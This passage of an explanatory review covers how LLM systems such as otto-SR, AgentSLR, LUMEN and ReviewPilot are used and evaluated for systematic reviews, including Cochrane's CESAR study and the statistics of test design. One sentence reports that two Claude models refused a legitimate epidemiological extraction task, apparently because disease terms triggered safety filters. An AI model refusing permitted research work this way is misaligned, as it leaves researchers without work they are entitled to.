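4. o3-mini-high, a version of o3-mini that reasons for longer, extracts the data.
5. The extracted results go into a meta-analysis.

The page lists no model for judging risk of bias, a task the team later added to its tests. The developers fixed the order of otto-SR's steps, so it is closer to what Cruz and colleagues call a workflow than to an agent that plans its own work.

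*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* appeared as a preprint in June 2025, and its current abstract describes four phases of testing.

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 citations, 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points, 495 studies, 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
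| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies, 12 reviews | AC2 of 0.98 (RoB 2), 0.95 (Newcastle-Ottawa), 0.74 (QUADAS-2) | no comparison group |
| 4. Updating | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 citations | 114 eligible studies | 64 in the original reviews |

The Newcastle-Ottawa scale is for studies without randomisation, and QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic tests. In the fourth phase, the updated meta-analyses gave newly significant results in two reviews, and in one review a result was no longer significant.

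### Whether the human comparison was fair

The people in the first two phases were "graduate-level human researchers", and the team's earlier abstracts call their method a dual human workflow, which normally means that two people check every item. These researchers missed 18.3% of the relevant studies, which is poor for a pair. On Cochrane Crowd, pairs of briefly trained volunteers missed 2.5% and single volunteers missed 13.4%. The volunteers judged only abstracts, however, while otto-SR's team scored everyone against the original reviews' decisions after full-text reading, which are harder to match. Even so, much of otto-SR's 15-point lead may come from a weak comparison group.

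The same goes for data extraction. People working without AI were 89.0% accurate in the six working reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied. Otto-SR's lead would shrink from 13 percentage points to four against that figure, although the two studies used different data fields and marked accuracy differently.

otto-SR's 93.1% also leaves a lot to correct. The test had about nine data points per study, so if errors are unrelated, otto-SR would get every data point right in only about half the studies.

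For extraction and risk of bias, the otto-SR team built the reference standard by having adjudicators check the original reviewers' answers without knowing whose they were. This is better than trusting the published answers. But if the adjudicators looked only at items where otto-SR and the review differed, their corrections could only raise otto-SR's score, while an equally good answer from the human group might still have counted as wrong. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, adds that the otto-SR team used a language model as a judge in its evaluation. Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour their own outputs.

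The risk-of-bias result, an AC2 of 0.98, is the hardest to believe. The four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested on RoB 2 had AC2 values of at most 0.45. Experts applying the tool without shared instructions barely agree with one another, so a near-perfect score is a reason to examine how the team made the reference standard. AC2 can also be high when kappa is low if nearly all the ratings are alike, so the 0.98 means little without the full table of ratings.

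### Twelve Cochrane reviews

The fourth phase is closest to real use. The difference between 114 studies and 64 could have several causes. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original search. The Cochrane reviewers may have overlooked others, or seen them and rejected them for a good reason.

The first version of the abstract, which the librarian Price (2025) reproduced, gives a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review that the original authors had "likely missed", with an interquartile range of 1 to 6.5. For 12 reviews, those quartiles require a total of at least 39 missed studies, so if "missed" excludes newer trials, most of the 50 or so extra studies were available to the original authors. The later abstract omits the median and does not divide the 114 studies into older and newer ones. The counts have also changed, as a 2025 project page, Cao's *Automation of Systematic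 Reviews with Large Language Models*, lists all 64 original studies and 54 additional ones, for a total of 118 rather than 114.

otto-SR also lost some eligible studies. The abstract reports that it wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual formula for quartiles, an upper value of 0.25 in 12 reviews means that otto-SR wrongly excluded at least one study in three of them.

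Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews, so the system did not reach the figure of 114 alone. This checking may have been a lot of work, because at the specificity measured in the first phase, otto-SR would wrongly keep about 3,000 of the 146,276 citations, or 27 for every eligible study. According to the later abstract, people also verified the screening and extraction before the team accepted the meta-analyses, so the three changes in significance are results of otto-SR and its human checkers together.

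Those changes are also weak evidence of accuracy, because any update that nearly doubles the number of studies will change whether some results are statistically significant. A better test would be to ask the Cochrane authors whether they would have included the extra studies, without telling them where the studies came from.

### From "superhuman" to "high performance"

According to the first abstract, language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". It equates the two days with about 12 work-years. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes a year for each review. A year from start to publication includes a lot of waiting, and updating an existing review should take less work than writing a new one.

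Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 still claimed superhuman performance, but the current preprint abstract describes "high performance" on three tasks and omits the figures of two days and 12 work-years. The preprint's description is fairer, because otto-SR probably matches or beats graduate researchers on screening and extraction, but nobody has shown that it can replace a good review team.

Independent tests would help, especially because the models may have learned some of the published reviews in training. But outsiders cannot easily run otto-SR. Its developers had not released it publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, a survey by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, found that reports of good performance seldom come with safeguards that others can check. Two members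 of the otto-SR team, Cao and David Moher, helped write the survey.

Cochrane considered otto-SR for CESAR, a study that Tahmasebi and colleagues described in October 2026. Gartlehner reports in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that Cochrane received 48 submissions and shortlisted nine tools, including otto-SR, but ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest. CESAR will drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 95%. The human reviewers compared with otto-SR had a sensitivity of 81.7%, so they would have narrowly passed the first test and almost certainly failed the second.

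### AgentSLR and the epidemiologists

The Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London is reviewing the research on nine diseases that WHO considers epidemic threats, including Ebola and Zika. Its reviewers collect the numbers that disease modellers need, such as how many people each patient infects. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) worked with the group to build AgentSLR, a system for the same work, and score it against the group's own decisions.

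AgentSLR searches three databases, downloads the papers that are free to read, screens the abstracts, turns each remaining PDF into text, and screens the full texts by stricter rules. To extract data, the model first checks whether a paper contains a given type of data, then fills in a form through software that rejects entries in the wrong format. AgentSLR can also draft a report, but Padarha and colleagues did not test that part.

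None of the five models tested in early 2026 was best at everything. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average F1, 0.74, at an estimated cost of $277 per disease. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 for $1,348, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 0.70 for $14. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, probably because their safety filters reacted to terms about dangerous diseases. No model averaged an F1 above 0.67 for filling in the extracted fields.

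Six epidemiologists then checked a sample of the output from gpt-oss-120b.

| Type of data | Share of flagged items that were relevant | Accuracy of the filled-in fields | Competence (1 = incompetent, 7 = autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease parameters | 66% | 77% | 4.2 |
| Outbreaks | 61% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Transmission models | 40% | 83% | 2.8 |

The experts found the irrelevant items easy to spot and said the output gave them a starting point they could correct. They saw only what the system had extracted, so these ratings do not cover what it missed. The system repeatedly recorded figures cited from earlier research as a paper's own findings. In a meta-analysis, this mistake would count the same patients twice.

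The conference abstract for *AgentSLR* says the system reached "performance comparable to human researchers" on nine diseases. The later paper covers screening for seven diseases and extraction for four, and concludes that language models are "not at the capability threshold to replace expert judgment". The later conclusion is better supported, because Padarha and colleagues compared the models with the experts' labels, not with a second team doing the same work, so they had no human score to compare with AgentSLR's.

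According to the abstract, AgentSLR also cut the time for a review from about seven weeks to 20 hours, making it 58 times faster. The researchers estimated that for an average disease, people would need 385 hours of labour to screen 9,132 abstracts and 1,102 full texts and extract data from 395 papers. That is 19 times as long as AgentSLR took. The factor of 58 comes from assuming that people work eight hours a day while the computer runs day and night. Neither figure includes the time experts would spend correcting the output.

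### Whether more agents help

Developers divide a review among agents so that each agent gets shorter instructions and less text to keep track of, a cheap model can do most of the reading, and one agent can check another. But these gains have to outweigh the errors agents make when they hand work to one another.

Huang and Lin tested this in LUMEN, their pipeline of 11 agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini each score every abstract from 1 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 settles disagreements. In March 2026, Huang and Lin compared this arrangement with each model working alone on two sets of expert-labelled records. The table shows the results when records with an undecided score of 3 were kept.

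| Arrangement | First set: relevant records kept | First set: specificity | Second set: relevant records kept | Second set: specificity | Fees, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 9 of 10 | 69% | 36 of 38 | 94% | $60.22 |
| Gemini alone | 8 of 10 | 65% | 36 of 38 | 77% | $19.89 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini alone | 9 of 10 | 70% | 32 of 38 | 82% | $2.73 |
| All three | 9 of 10 | 62% | 36 of 38 | 76% | $22.90 |

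The three models together found as many relevant records as the best single model but kept more irrelevant ones. With a stricter cut-off of 4, the team found only 5 of 10 relevant records in one set and 22 of 38 in the other, while Claude alone found 8 and 29. Huang and Lin conclude that dividing the work hurts screening, but their test can't fully support this because it also compares different models. Claude read every abstract when it worked alone, but only the disputed ones when it worked in the team. A fairer test would compare one Claude screener with a team of two Claude screeners and a Claude arbiter.

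To extract data, LUMEN has Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper three times and GPT-5.4 resolve any differences. Across five reviews, this produced enough matching data for 34 meta-analyses, compared with 22 when Gemini read each paper once and six when Claude Sonnet did. It cost about three times as much. Claude did badly largely because it copied each outcome's name exactly from the paper, so the software didn't match trials that had measured the same outcome under different names. A list of standard names in the prompt might have solved this without extra agents.

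The number of meta-analyses is also a poor measure of quality. In a review of heart failure drugs, LUMEN's 34 meta-analyses include hazard ratios for quality of life, kidney function and blood sugar control. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, so it makes no sense for an average score on a quality-of-life questionnaire. I² was at least 90% for all three outcomes, a sign that the system had probably pooled results that should not have been combined.

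Huang and Lin could compare 13 of LUMEN's results with published meta-analyses, and all 13 pointed in the same direction as the published ones. Four results for the heart failure drugs were within 1% of the published figures, which is impressive, but they came from large trials with clearly reported results. Matching only the direction is an easy test. In a review of gallbladder surgery, all four comparable results matched even though LUMEN could not get the PDFs of nine of the 15 studies in the published review.

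*ReviewPilot* instead uses a lead agent to coordinate four specialists, one of which writes detailed screening guidance and coding rules for the specific review. Its developers compared it in 2026 with AgentSLR and with a single prompt, using 5,614 abstracts from the Imperial group's reviews, 854 of them relevant. ReviewPilot had the highest F1, averaged over relevant and irrelevant records, with all three models tested. That average doesn't show how many relevant papers each system missed, but readers can calculate the number from the other published figures.

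| Model | Measure | Single prompt | AgentSLR | ReviewPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Sensitivity | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| | Records left to read | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sensitivity | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| | Records left to read | 45% | 33% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Sensitivity | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| | Records left to read | 54% | 42% | 29% |

With every model, ReviewPilot missed more relevant papers than any other method. With DeepSeek, it rejected about 110 of the 854 relevant papers, while the single prompt rejected about 40. ReviewPilot scored higher because it left much less to read. For a systematic review, where sensitivity matters most, the single prompt might be the better choice. The developers had refined ReviewPilot on these records, so it may do worse on a new review.

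The extraction test covered five fields in 178 papers. ReviewPilot's F1 was only 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than the single prompt's. AgentSLR scored lower than the single prompt with every model and cost about three times as much. However, the ReviewPilot team had changed AgentSLR's reasoning settings and, when AgentSLR rejected a paper, counted its answers as blank. So far, there is little evidence that several agents do better than one well-instructed model. Reading a paper more than once seems to help with extraction, but that does not require many agents.

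### How an early error passes down the chain

Small losses at each step add up. If a system finds 90% of 100 eligible trials, keeps 95% of those at the abstract stage, downloads 80% of the remaining papers, keeps 95% of those at the full-text stage and extracts the main result correctly from 93% of the rest, it ends up with correct main results for about 60 of the 100 trials.

| Step | Success rate | Trials remaining |
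|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 90 |
| Abstract screening | 95% | 86 |
| Download | 80% | 68 |
| Full-text screening | 95% | 65 |
| Extraction of the main result | 93% | 60 |

The rates are invented, but the download rate is realistic. In a trial run on biomedical papers, ReviewPilot failed to download 336 of the 1,705 reports it had kept. Developers who publish only screening and extraction scores leave out the largest loss here.

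If the system loses trials at random, the pooled result will be less precise but not biased, but the losses are seldom random. A system that can read only free papers, or that overlooks statistically non-significant results, will lose some kinds of trials more often than others. Later steps cannot reveal this because they use only the remaining trials.

Padarha and colleagues measured how abstract screening affects the share of relevant papers a model finds. When gpt-oss-120b screened the abstracts and then the full texts, it found 81%. When people had screened the abstracts first, it found 92% at the full-text stage. When it skipped the abstracts and read every full text, it found 89%, so most of the drop from 92% to 81% came from the model's abstract screening. But skipping that stage more than doubled the running time, raised the cost of converting PDFs from $37 to $303, and let through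 more irrelevant papers. A team could instead pay people to screen the abstracts and have the model screen the full texts, since full texts take people much longer to screen than abstracts.

Later steps can still reject a wrongly included paper, but a wrong number can reach the conclusion. In the gallbladder review, Gemini's single reading led to an odds ratio of 0.88 for bile duct problems, meaning fewer with keyhole surgery than with open surgery. Huang and Lin give 2.15 as the correct value, meaning about twice as many. But 2.15 is also LUMEN's own result, and it came from five studies while Gemini's came from 17, so the true value is uncertain. Still, the two results would lead a surgeon to opposite views, and nothing in the statistics would have looked wrong, with I² at 0% for Gemini's 17 studies.

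An agent that writes or checks the draft is unlikely to catch a reversed result. LUMEN's last agent checks the draft's citations, but a sentence can cite the right study and still reverse its result. A person or another agent has to go back to the trial report to find the error.

### What a record of reasons and sources makes checkable

ReviewPilot is designed to let people trace a result back through the steps that produced it. For each abstract, the model gives a likelihood from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include" and a sentence naming the rule that decided it. For each extracted value, the model gives a quotation and page number, and ordinary software searches the PDF for the quotation. If the software finds it, ReviewPilot labels the field "verified".

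The label shows that the quotation is real, but not that it supports the value. For 70% to 71% of fields in the test on 178 papers, ReviewPilot gave the complete right answer with at least one quotation that the software could find. The single prompt did so for 53% to 56%, although its answers were nearly as accurate by F1. ReviewPilot's main advantage in extraction was therefore making answers easier to check.

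Recorded reasons are similarly useful because a reviewer can group the exclusions by reason and read a few from each group to quickly find a rule that the model has misunderstood. In ReviewPilot's biomedical run, a researcher reinstated four studies of models taking exams. However, if ReviewPilot's software can't find the quotation behind an exclusion, it flags the record for a person but leaves it excluded, so the review can lose a study if nobody reads the flag.

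Reviewers often change a criterion or definition halfway through a review. When they do, ReviewPilot marks all later results that depended on the old version as out of date until someone reruns those steps. Without these marks, some papers can end up screened under the old rule and others under the new one.

PARIS relies even more heavily on records. Cruz and colleagues built it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a "conductor" that starts 15 specialised agents in turn. Each agent writes its results to a file and never exchanges messages with the others. The conductor checks that the file exists and has the right format before starting the next agent. It also stops three times for a person to decide on borderline papers, on whether the collection of papers is good enough, and on the outline of the text.

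For the second decision, PARIS scores the collection of papers from 0 to 100, using factors such as how the papers cite one another and how they are spread over years and journals. In a test on chatbots in university teaching, the researcher used the score to improve the collection, and it rose from 74.6 to 81.9. Cruz and colleagues point out that a collection can score well and still lack relevant studies. So far, only an agent inside PARIS has judged the finished drafts.

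Cruz and colleagues used the saved files to find out what had gone wrong in their two test runs. PARIS had failed to retrieve some papers, and the number of included studies had changed as one agent passed it to the next. The system now recounts the studies from the log of individual decisions, because an agent's summary can be wrong. The team also found that some decisions reserved for a person were missing from the record or had been delegated, so a log of human checks is useful only if it shows who made each decision and what they looked at.

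## Testing a tool against expert reviewers

A published score is useful to a review team only if it predicts how well the tool will do on their own review. Many scores are probably too high because the researchers tuned the tool to the test, the model's training data included the answers, or the test was easier than a real review. Even a fair score may come from a model that its developer has since replaced, or be based on so few relevant studies that it could be off by ten points.

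### Prompts tuned on the test data

People who test a language model usually run a prompt, look at the errors, reword a criterion and try again. If they then report the best prompt's score on the same records, that score will be too high, because the prompt probably did well on those records partly by chance.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on a set of records that includes 40 relevant ones, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. Each prompt has an 8% chance of finding at least 39 of the 40. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, there would be an 81% chance that at least one prompt found that many, and the researcher could report a sensitivity of at least 97.5%. Real prompts share many of their errors, so luck adds less. But researchers also reword criteria to include specific studies that the model missed, and the next review won't contain those studies.

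The usual remedy in machine learning is to divide the records before starting. The researchers tune the prompt on one part, then fix the prompt, model, settings and cut-off, and run the tool once on the other part, the locked test set. If they look at the result and change the prompt again, they need a new test set. People who only write prompts may not realise that this applies to them. Cochrane quotes RAISE, a set of recommendations for using AI responsibly in reviews: "Writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool."

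A team that will use the tool only in its own review can tune it on some of that review's records and test it on the rest. Developers who say their tool works on new reviews have to test it on whole reviews that they didn't use for tuning, because a prompt tuned on half of one review's records will also suit the other half.

### Reviews the model has already seen

Most researchers test tools on finished reviews because the answers already exist. Those answers are usually public, so they may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A published review lists the studies it included, and a model that has memorized the list can select the right trials without applying the inclusion criteria. Locking the test set doesn't help, because the answers may have been in the training data before the researchers began.

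Researchers can check for contamination by asking the model to name a review's included studies without giving it any records. If it can name them, the review is a poor test. Even if it can't, the review may be contaminated, because a model may recognise a title it could not have produced unprompted.

A safer approach is to use reviews published after the model's training data ends, as Jung and colleagues did for SciConBench. Such a test set goes out of date, because the next model may have trained on those reviews too. It also fails if the tool can search the web and find the published answers. The best protection is to test the tool in a review that is still under way, because nobody has published the answers yet.

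### Easy topics and selective reporting

A tool that screens drug trials well may do badly on a vaguer topic such as overcrowding in emergency departments. Researchers can make a test easier by leaving out scanned papers or ones they could not download.

A weak screening tool can look accurate when most of the records it screens are eligible. In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, the AI systems screened full texts with a sensitivity of at least 99% and an accuracy of 75% to 93%, but a specificity of only 6% to 22%, meaning they rejected very few of the ineligible papers. Accuracy was this high only because at least two thirds of the papers were eligible, and a tool that kept every paper would have been about as accurate.

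In full-text screening, the share of eligible papers is often much lower. In one of the semaglutide reviews, 8 of the 28 full texts were eligible. A tool with 99% sensitivity and 22% specificity would have kept about 24 of the 28, with an accuracy of 44%. Readers could not have seen this problem from the sensitivity and accuracy alone, but the researchers, who had deliberately favoured sensitivity, also published the specificity.

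Researchers who try several models, prompts, cut-offs and measures can choose which results to publish, and a company can leave a test unpublished if its tool did badly. This matters because developers run many of the tests themselves, as the publishing news service Knowledgespeak noted in its report on the launch of Cochrane's study of AI tools. Readers can detect selective reporting if the researchers registered a protocol naming the main measure before the test began.

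### A survey of 229 studies

Lai and colleagues checked how often researchers take such precautions. They searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 and found 229 studies that had tested language models on review tasks against a reference standard. Many studies covered several tasks, for a total of 440. For all but one of these tasks (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test set before they tuned the prompts.

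Some of them may have locked it without saying so, and some may have used a single prompt they never tuned. The survey therefore can't show how many scores are inflated, or by how much. But a reader can almost never tell from a paper whether its score is inflated.

The survey also scored, from 0 to 1, how completely the studies described their methods. The average was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Without the model details, other researchers can't repeat a test, and without a protocol, they can't tell whether the authors chose the main measure after running it.

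Lai and colleagues judged the risk to be low in 60.6% of their assessments of the studies' methods, which seems hard to reconcile with the missing safeguards. This may be because they adapted QUADAS-2, which rates several aspects of a study separately, so a study can be rated low risk for its reference standard even if it leaked its test data.

Researchers claimed that the model outperformed a comparator in 64.8% of tasks and that it was ready for practical use in 47.5%. They nearly always qualified the second claim, for example by advising that a person check the output. This is sensible advice, but readers can't use it to work out how far to discount the score.

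### Repeated runs and replaced models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as GPT-5 did in the joint-infection test. The output of the search tool Elicit has also differed between repeated searches, according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on such tools.

Average sensitivity can hide whether a tool misses the same records every time. Suppose two tools each find 36 of 40 relevant records per run. One misses the same four every time, and the other misses four at random. Running the second tool twice and keeping anything it selects in either run would cut its misses from 10% to about 1%, though it would also let in more irrelevant records. Rerunning the first tool would find none of the records it missed. If a researcher publishes only the average sensitivity, a team can't tell whether rerunning the tool would help.

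Running a tool repeatedly on the same records doesn't make the test larger. Ten runs on 40 relevant records produce 400 decisions, but they cover only 40 records. If a researcher treats the decisions as independent, the confidence interval will be far too narrow.

Model changes are harder to guard against than random variation. Cao and colleagues found fewer relevant studies when they ran their screening prompt on a newer model, and the maker of a review tool can switch models without renaming the product. A team should record the exact model version and the date of each run, and repeat its test whenever the version changes.

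Published tests also lag behind the models. The study of Claude in six working reviews appeared in a journal in December 2025, but it tested three versions that Anthropic released between November 2023 and June 2024. Newer models usually do better, so an old score may understate what a current model can do. But a newer model can also do worse with the same prompt, so an old score is not a guaranteed minimum.

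### How Cochrane's CESAR study works

Cochrane designed CESAR, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, to test tools inside real reviews and replace them as better ones appear. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that its design copies a type of drug trial in which several treatments share one control group, and researchers add or drop treatments during the trial. Doctors used such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic.

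Developers submitted 48 tools in late 2025. Cochrane staff kept 18 that were already available, had been through some evaluation, would be affordable and covered the relevant tasks. They scored these 18, giving double weight to the quality of the evaluations and to how closely each tool followed RAISE. Seven volunteer experts then considered the nine highest-scoring tools, removed two because they had no public evaluation studies, and ranked the other seven. The experts' top two were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and the other five are in reserve.

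The selection relied on developers' own descriptions of their tools, because nobody at Cochrane had yet tested them in use. According to Gartlehner, Laser AI scored 6 out of 10 for following RAISE, while otto-SR, Elicit, ASReview and Loon Lens each scored 7. Laser AI must have done better on other criteria or impressed the experts more.

Cochrane excluded agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight, and gave low priority to tools that leave users to write their own prompts. Readers will therefore learn little from CESAR's results about systems that run a whole review by themselves, or about how well a general chatbot works when a team pastes in its criteria. Cochrane had also hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one was among the final seven, and it could not extract data.

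The researchers plan to use the tools in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews over six to eight months. They chose the updates for convenience and will assign the tools by block randomisation, which keeps the groups similar in size. They will compare people without the tool, people with it, and the tool alone on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

Review updates protect well against contamination. A model may have seen the earlier version of the review, but that version contains no decisions about trials published since. But an update may add only a few studies, which leaves little to test the tool on.

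CESAR measures more than accuracy:

- **Stability:** the researchers run each fully automated task ten times within one day and compare the sensitivity.
- **Time:** they count everything from the start of a task to the verified output, so the time people spend checking is included.
- **Usability:** reviewers fill in a standard questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, and describe what helped or hindered them.
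- **Errors:** a major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. A moderate error might affect how someone interprets the data but would not lead to a wrong conclusion. An inconsequential difference would most likely affect neither.

Ten runs in one day will show random variation in the answers, but not the effect of a new model version a month later. The CESAR researchers also plan to trace how errors change meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Gartlehner's *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* describes CESAR as the first study that aims to measure these effects.

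### The limits for dropping a tool

Gartlehner presented the stopping limits on 27 April 2026 at a webinar in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). The study's protocol, published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, takes precedence if it differs from the presentation.

| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is | Or if the upper 95% confidence limit is |
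|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Sensitivity, data extraction | below 90% | below 98% |
| Major errors, data extraction | above 3% | above 2.5% |

A tool also has to reach set scores for usability, with 57 as the minimum and 75 as the higher standard.

There was no agreed standard for how good a tool must be, so the researchers took the accuracy limits from a survey of what people in the field expect. Three quarters of respondents expected accuracy above the lower limit, and a quarter expected accuracy above the higher one. The researchers took the limits for major errors from the study of Claude in six working reviews.

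Human reviewers would often fail to meet these limits. The single screeners in the Cochrane Crowd trial, whose upper limit was 91.2%, would have been dropped from CESAR. In the six working reviews, both groups fell short of the 90% minimum for extraction, although CESAR may score extraction differently. The limits describe what reviewers would like from a tool, which is apparently more than they manage themselves. CESAR therefore needs its human-only group, because if people also fall below 90% in these updates, that limit would be a poor reason to reject a tool.

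The second limit for major errors looks like a mistake. For the other measures, CESAR drops a tool only if even the favourable end of the confidence interval is not good enough. For errors, the favourable end is the lower one, but the slide's heading refers to the upper one. Applied as written, the rule would reject both groups in the six working reviews, whose upper ends were 2.8% and 3.1%. If the lower end was intended, both groups would pass, with lower ends of 2.2% and 2.4%.

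### A financial link, and no results yet

The Wellcome Trust and Cochrane fund CESAR. Cochrane also pays the two developers a minimum contribution for taking part, which allows it to hold them to a contract on matters such as data protection. Cochrane says that choosing the tools is not an endorsement.

Gartlehner, who leads the study, disclosed a more serious conflict of interest. RTI International, a US research institute, partners with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. According to the National Academies, Gartlehner is associate director of a centre that RTI runs with the University of North Carolina. Gartlehner reports no personal ties to either tool and does not use them in reviews.

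The stopping limits leave little room for favouritism, because the researchers set them in advance and anyone can check the arithmetic. But classifying an error as major or moderate takes judgement, and a few of these decisions could determine whether a tool stays in the study. People with no connection to RTI should classify the errors, without knowing which tool produced the data.

Cochrane originally aimed for interim analyses in mid-2026 and results late in the year. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings before the end of the year. As of 23 November, Cochrane's list of methods news included no findings.

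### The screening rule with 40 relevant records

Suppose a tool finds 34 of 40 relevant records in CESAR, so its sensitivity is 85%, above the 80% minimum. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson formula for proportions, runs from 71% to 93%. The upper limit is below 95%, so the researchers drop the tool.

If the tool finds 36 of 40 relevant studies, its sensitivity is 90%, with a confidence interval from 77% to 96%. It stays in consideration because the data have not ruled out a sensitivity of 95%. They have not shown that it reaches 95% either, since the interval also includes 80%.

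With 35 records, the decision to keep or reject the tool depends on the formula used for the confidence interval. Researchers would reject the tool using Wilson's formula, which gives an upper limit of 94.5%, but keep it using the Clopper–Pearson formula, which produces wider intervals and gives 95.8%. They should therefore choose the formula before they see the data.

The 80% minimum has almost no effect. When there are at least five relevant records, any tool that scores below 80% also has an upper Wilson confidence limit below 95%, so the second rule would remove it anyway.

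The table shows how likely tools of different quality are to stay in, assuming that their errors on different records are unrelated.

| True sensitivity | Chance of staying with 40 relevant records (36 needed) | Chance of staying with 200 relevant records (184 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 63% | 21% |
| 85% | 26% | under 1% |

With 40 relevant records, the rule rarely rejects a good tool, but a tool that misses 15% of relevant studies still has about a one-in-four chance of passing. Weak tools are most likely to pass when the test is small.

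CESAR may well test its tools on few relevant studies. In otto-SR's update of 12 Cochrane reviews, the number of eligible studies rose from 64 to 114, or about four more per review. At that rate, 10 to 15 updates would add about 40 to 60 studies. If each update uses only one of the two tools, each tool would be tested on 20 to 30. With 25 relevant studies, a tool must find 22 to stay in CESAR, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would have a 47% chance of doing so. The test of abstract screening would be larger if CESAR also counts abstracts that reviewers kept but later rejected after reading the full text.

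### How many relevant records it takes to prove 95%

To show that a tool's sensitivity is at least 95%, researchers need the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to reach 95%. This requires at least 59 relevant records, even if the tool finds them all. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would find all n relevant records with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 records and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%.

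Even a very good tool can easily fail this test, because a single miss is enough. A larger test can allow some misses.

| Misses allowed | Relevant records needed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 97% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 37% | 96% |

A tool that really finds 99% of relevant studies would fail a test with 59 relevant records nearly half the time. Researchers who expect a sensitivity of about 99% should plan for about 181 relevant records, and those who expect 97% need several hundred.

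One review rarely has that many eligible studies. The 12 reviews that otto-SR updated had about five each before the update, 64 in total. If a tool found all five in one such review, the lower limit for its sensitivity would be only 55%. The 64 studies combined would be just enough, but only if the tool found every one.

Studies pooled from several reviews provide less information than the same number of unrelated studies, because errors within a review tend to be correlated. A model that misreads one criterion may reject every study that depends on it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of relevant studies per review and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same review. If ρ were 0.2, the 64 studies would provide about as much information as 34 unrelated ones. Researchers should also report the result for each review,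 since the average can be good even if the tool failed badly on one of them.

A team could instead test the tool on its own records, but it would still have to screen many of them to measure sensitivity precisely. In the earlier example, with 100 relevant records among 10,000, people would have to screen about 5,900 records to find 59 relevant ones, which is more than half of the work they hoped to avoid. If they screened only 10% to 20%, as Hilkenmeier and colleagues suggest, they would find about 10 to 20 relevant records. Even if the tool found all of those, the lower limit for its sensitivity would be between 74% and 86%.

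The team can add relevant studies it already knows, for example from an earlier version of the review. This takes little extra work and makes the sensitivity estimate more precise, but the model may have seen those studies listed in the earlier version. Studies that someone has already found may also be easier to recognise than those still to be found.

A small test is still worth doing because it can reveal that a tool has failed on a particular topic. In a presentation to the National Academies, Laser AI recommended separate checks for every review. If a tool's sensitivity on the new topic were only 60%, it would have less than a 1% chance of finding all of ten relevant records. At 80% sensitivity, the chance would be 11%. A team whose tool finds all ten can therefore rule out a sensitivity as low as 60%, but not one of 80%.

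## How errors reach clinical decisions and whether human checking stops them

An error in a review affects a patient only if it changes the pooled result or the certainty rating, a guideline panel relies on that result, and a doctor follows the guideline. Most errors get no further than the review. In the known cases where an error reached a guideline, people had done the review. Nobody seems to have traced a language model's error that far.

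### A missed trial, a wrong number and a misjudged bias

A missed trial matters most when there are few others. Suppose each trial of a painkiller has 100 patients in each arm, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a fixed-effect analysis of all the trials gives an average pain reduction of 2 points. A tool misses one trial, which found a reduction of 4 points.

| Eligible trials | Pooled reduction, all trials (95% CI) | Pooled reduction, one trial missed (95% CI) |
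|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 (0.61 to 3.39) | 1.33 (−0.27 to 2.93) |
| 20 | 2.00 (1.38 to 2.62) | 1.89 (1.26 to 2.53) |

The loss makes no practical difference with 20 trials, but with four, the interval now includes the possibility of no benefit. A guideline panel would probably downgrade the evidence for imprecision and might stop recommending the drug, and some patients would then get a different one.

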